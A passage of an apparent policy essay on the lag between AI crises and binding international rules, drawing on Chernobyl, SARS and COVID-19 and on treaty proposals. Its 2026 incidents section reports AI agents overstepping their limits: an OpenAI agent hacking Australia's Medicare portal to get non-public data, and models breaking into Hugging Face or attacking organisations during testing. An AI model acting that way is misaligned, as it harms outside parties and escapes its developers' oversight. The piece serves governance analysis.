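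The nine-month trend is also only about three years old, and growth was much faster in 2023. For a lag as long as MARPOL's, we can sensibly say only that the technology would be very different by the end. Sixteen and a half years ago was the summer of 2010, more than five years before OpenAI was founded.

### Official responses since ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The release drew governments' attention to AI much as an accident might have, so it gives a rough idea of how quickly they act.

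| Response | Date | Time since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Governments issue a declaration at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain | November 2023 | 11 months |
| The EU adopts its AI Act | June 2024 | 18½ months |
| The Council of Europe opens a convention on AI for signature | September 2024 | 21 months |
| A UN scientific panel on AI meets for the first time | July 2026 | About 3 years 7 months |
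| The European Commission can enforce the Act against developers of general-purpose models | August 2026 | 3 years 8 months |

The EU adopted its AI law fairly quickly because the Commission had proposed it in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT. After ChatGPT appeared, legislators hurried to add rules for systems like it to a text they had not designed for them. The Commission's enforcement powers began more than five years after the proposal. By then, based on Epoch AI's growth rates, the computing power sold each quarter was roughly sixty times what it had been when ChatGPT appeared.

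The AI Act binds 27 countries without needing ratification, which makes it more like a national law than a treaty. Global responses, such as the non-binding Bletchley declaration, have demanded much less of governments. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, the legal scholar Chesterman (2026) recounts that several governments set up AI safety institutes around the time of the declaration, but two years later the British and American ones had new names and the 2025 summit was about "AI action" instead of AI safety. In 2024 a UN report estimated that seven rich countries took part in all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while a hundred others took part in none. Chesterman, who worked on the report, writes that at the UN's summit that year there was "no appetite and even less money" for an ambitious new institution.

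### From the incidents of 2026 to official inquiries

In 2026 governments had actual incidents to respond to. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

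The best-documented case is the breach of a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another government body, it hacked into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records.

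OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after searching through billions of past agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, at an address for tips from the public. Staff saw the message the next day and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The news took nine days from the email to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

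The government then ordered a rapid review and accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November. One was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, a blog that tracks such incidents. The government also said it would create an AI safety regulator, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). It plans to introduce legislation in 2027. If parliament passes it by the end of that year, the law will come about eighteen months after the breach.

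OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the breach, and the government made its announcement 144 days after the breach. Swedish monitors detected the radiation from Chernobyl within two days. Iraq's nuclear programme is a closer parallel, since inspectors learned of it years after it began. Counting the lag from the day a government hears of an AI incident leaves out the time when only the developer knew, or nobody did. AI keeps improving during that time too.

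The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October, about three months after OpenAI's disclosure and two months after the Commission's new powers began. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) called this the first test of enforcement. Formal investigations could open in December or January, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. But the AI Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers therefore dispute whether the Act applies. The Commission might still argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. If it loses that argument, the Act, adopted in 2024, will have failed to cover one of the main ways AI caused trouble two years later.

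The US Federal Trade Commission began its own inquiry in the summer and confirmed in October that it had sent subpoenas to both companies, CBS News reported. It used its existing power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. The European and American inquiries could start within months because the authorities already had the legal powers they needed, as ICAO's Council did in 2001.

International action has been limited to speeches and proposals. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the Medicare breach in a speech at the United Nations in September (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight,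 disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. If leaders agreed on it in late 2027, almost a year and a half would have passed since the Medicare breach, and the compact might not be binding.

It is too early to call this a failure. By early December, less than six months had passed since the Medicare breach, and of the seven main rules that followed the historical shocks, states had adopted only the nuclear notification convention within six months. The known damage from the breach was also small. The record so far suggests that an AI incident can lead to a national inquiry in a few months, but it includes no example of one leading to a binding international rule.

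### Drafting rules for the next crisis

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) advise governments to prepare binding rules before a crisis, even if they will agree on them only afterwards. They argue that competition between the United States and China makes binding coordination on the most advanced AI close to impossible for now, but that a crisis could briefly change this. They call their approach "explicitly second-best" to agreeing on rules in time to prevent a crisis.

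The paper recommends "off-the-shelf" treaties. Governments would agree on the scope and main obligations in advance and divide the rest into modules, so that negotiators could choose the parts that suited the crisis. Existing institutions would carry out as much of the treaty as possible. The model is the 2016 Kigali Amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases. A complete American draft had been ready for years before other countries were willing to agree. Wilkinson and colleagues also want AI safety institutes to have formal roles in an emergency and governments to set up private channels with each other.

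The quick responses to Chernobyl and the 2001 attacks support this advice, but WHO's rejected 1998 draft shows that governments must also accept the main terms. Wilkinson and colleagues want states to agree on the core obligations early, and hope this will be easier while nothing is binding. But if rivalry prevents the United States and China from agreeing on limits now, it may also prevent them from agreeing on a serious draft.

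The paper's most useful new case is WannaCry, a malicious program that locked computers and demanded a ransom. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and it cost Britain's health service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks after the attack, but very little changed internationally. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this to the lack of an institution with the authority or a plan to respond. An AI incident that spread through software could follow the same course.

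In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, the policy writer Leicht wants short, modular proposals "in the drawer" that leaders could adopt at an emergency summit. Leicht also argues that fast progress could defeat slow negotiations because governments keep changing their minds about what AI is for and how much it matters. Talks that begin with deepfakes and jobs may end with military power, when more senior politicians take over and reopen earlier compromises. Something similar happened to the EU's AI Act, which nearly failed after AI became a major political issue. On this view, a long lag makes agreement less likely, as well as making the eventual text out of date.

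### Whether a warning would be enough

Some advocates of AI safety expect a "warning shot", an event serious enough to alarm governments but not so bad that they cannot recover. Such an event might not produce a treaty by itself. AI has no equivalent of the IAEA, where Cold War rivals could negotiate in 1986. After a failure in a power grid or a market, experts might argue for months about whether to blame the model, the company that installed it or an attacker. A government that saw AI as a source of national power might respond by developing it faster.

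Wilkinson and colleagues list similar conditions for a productive crisis. The harm should be undeniable and affect all the major powers about equally, and the field should already have trusted experts and a way to coordinate. The Medicare breach met few of these conditions, since it harmed one country and did little visible damage. A serious attack on banks in several countries would meet more of them. But governments can't choose which crisis occurs, so a plan that works only if these conditions are met is a weak safeguard.

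### Founding an agency before or after a disaster

Chesterman argues that major change in global institutions "requires crisis". The League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations followed the Second, and the IAEA followed the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. This suggests that an AI agency with real power is unlikely before a disaster.

The same examples show how slow it can be to wait for a crisis before planning an institution. The United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, but the IAEA was not founded until 1957. The UN Charter entered into force less than two months after Japan's surrender because the Allies had planned the organisation during the war. An agency founded after an AI disaster would have to hire staff and win governments' trust before it could do what ICAO or the IAEA did in their first months.

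A modest body founded early would avoid some of this delay, and the UN's scientific panel, which is already meeting, shows that governments will accept one. But to restrain a developer, it would eventually need the power to compel, which the G20 did not give the Financial Stability Board. Chesterman adds that a few private companies make many of the most important decisions, including what to build and when to release it. A body made up only of governments might not learn of a problem until a company chose to report it, as happened in Australia.

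### Agreeing on limits first

Other writers think waiting for a crisis is too dangerous because the first one could be irreversible. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction.

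Their draft would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ calculations. Developers had already used more than that to train several models available in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more than the equivalent of sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The draft would also restrict research on better training methods, because these could make models more capable without more computation.

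Scher and colleagues also argue against waiting because AI will become harder to monitor as chips spread and training methods improve. Inspectors can monitor it now because advanced training needs thousands of expensive chips that come from a few suppliers. Delay did not make tanker rules harder to enforce, because tankers remained just as easy to find and inspect. An AI treaty that took ten years might arrive too late for anyone to verify it.

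Under the proposal in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), states would limit frontier AI for a fixed period and set up a new organisation at the start. When the period ended, that organisation would specify the conditions for safely relaxing the limit. A country that wanted to leave would have to give four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a major AI data centre so far took about four months. Most treaties require longer notice, so Finke at least takes the industry's speed into account.

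In the historical cases, governments resisted the strictest rules, which required a great deal of them. These plans would require even more, because the United States and China would have to give up a technology that both consider essential to their power. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not yet exist. But their plan could begin with only those two countries, so it would not have to wait for dozens of ratifications. If both were frightened enough, and the other three permanent members of the Security Council did not object, the Council could in a day make some limits binding on every country.

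### Would higher stakes shorten the lag?

Governments might move much faster after an AI disaster than they did after an oil spill. The Security Council imposed counter-terrorism duties seventeen days after the September 11 attacks in 2001, which shows that frightened governments can act quickly when the major powers agree.

But the severity of a shock has not reliably predicted the length of the lag. SARS killed fewer than a thousand people, and binding rules followed after four years and three months. COVID-19 killed more than seven million by official counts, and the amended health regulations took more than five and a half years to enter into force. A more serious threat can make governments more willing to act, but it also makes them care more about what they would have to give up. An AI disaster could have the same effect if it also showed how powerful the technology had become.

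If chip sales keep growing at the current pace, a rule would have to take effect less than nine months after a crisis to be in force before sales double. Of the main rules that followed the seven shocks, only the nuclear notification convention took effect that quickly. An AI rule that restricted developers would require much more of governments than that convention did.

### Harm without a clear date or culprit

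Some AI harms may have no clear date from which to measure a lag. Job losses, dependence on a few companies or a rise in online fraud could build up over years, as climate change has. The seven historical lags are of little use for such harms, because they all begin with a sudden event or discovery. Rules for slow harms may take even longer, since no single event forces leaders to meet.

The exact date of the Medicare breach and the culprit are known only because OpenAI searched its own records and disclosed the breach. Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion in almost three months. If a criminal had run the agent on a downloaded model, the breach might never have been reported. A duty to report incidents would help, and governments have agreed on rules of this kind quickly before. But it would do little about developers who did not know what their agents had done or who were willing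 to break the law.

Governments can adopt new rules without identifying a culprit, as they did after the 2008 financial crisis. The lack of a culprit matters more when they have to decide whether AI caused a crisis. An outbreak that started with AI-assisted laboratory work might look like any other, and governments would then strengthen health rules but not AI rules.

### Learning from small incidents

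A more hopeful possibility is that AI will cause many small accidents before a large one. Australia is planning a regulator after a breach that exposed no known patient records, and nuclear experts used the lessons of Three Mile Island to write guidelines that became the basis for the conventions adopted after Chernobyl. A modest international body could collect reports of small AI accidents and use them to draft international rules.

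Learning from small accidents depends on having enough time before a large one. Seven years separated Three Mile Island from Chernobyl, and reactors did not change very much in that time. Most of the known AI incidents of 2026 came within a few months of each other. Small incidents can also mislead officials, who may see several end without serious harm and conclude that the next one will too. Such incidents are most informative about ordinary failures, and a break-in by a careless agent provides less evidence about a model that deliberately hides what it is doing.

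### Slowing development instead

Developers could also give governments more time by slowing down. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research is continuing.

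The AI Futures Project estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. By that estimate, it would take fifty to seventy-five such delays to make up for the five months states needed to strengthen international rules after Chernobyl. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress and could easily be wrong, but a small effect is plausible when one company delays one training run while its researchers and competitors keep working.

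A slowdown by the whole industry would do far more, especially if governments take a long time to act. If the doubling time rose from nine months to eighteen, growth over a lag as long as the 51 months after SARS would fall from 51-fold to about 7-fold. Over a five-month lag like the one after Chernobyl, it would fall only from 1.5-fold to 1.2-fold.

A company has little reason to slow down that much on its own, because a rival may catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that even if the whole United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. Of the main rules that followed the seven shocks, only the nuclear notification convention was adopted and in force in about that time.
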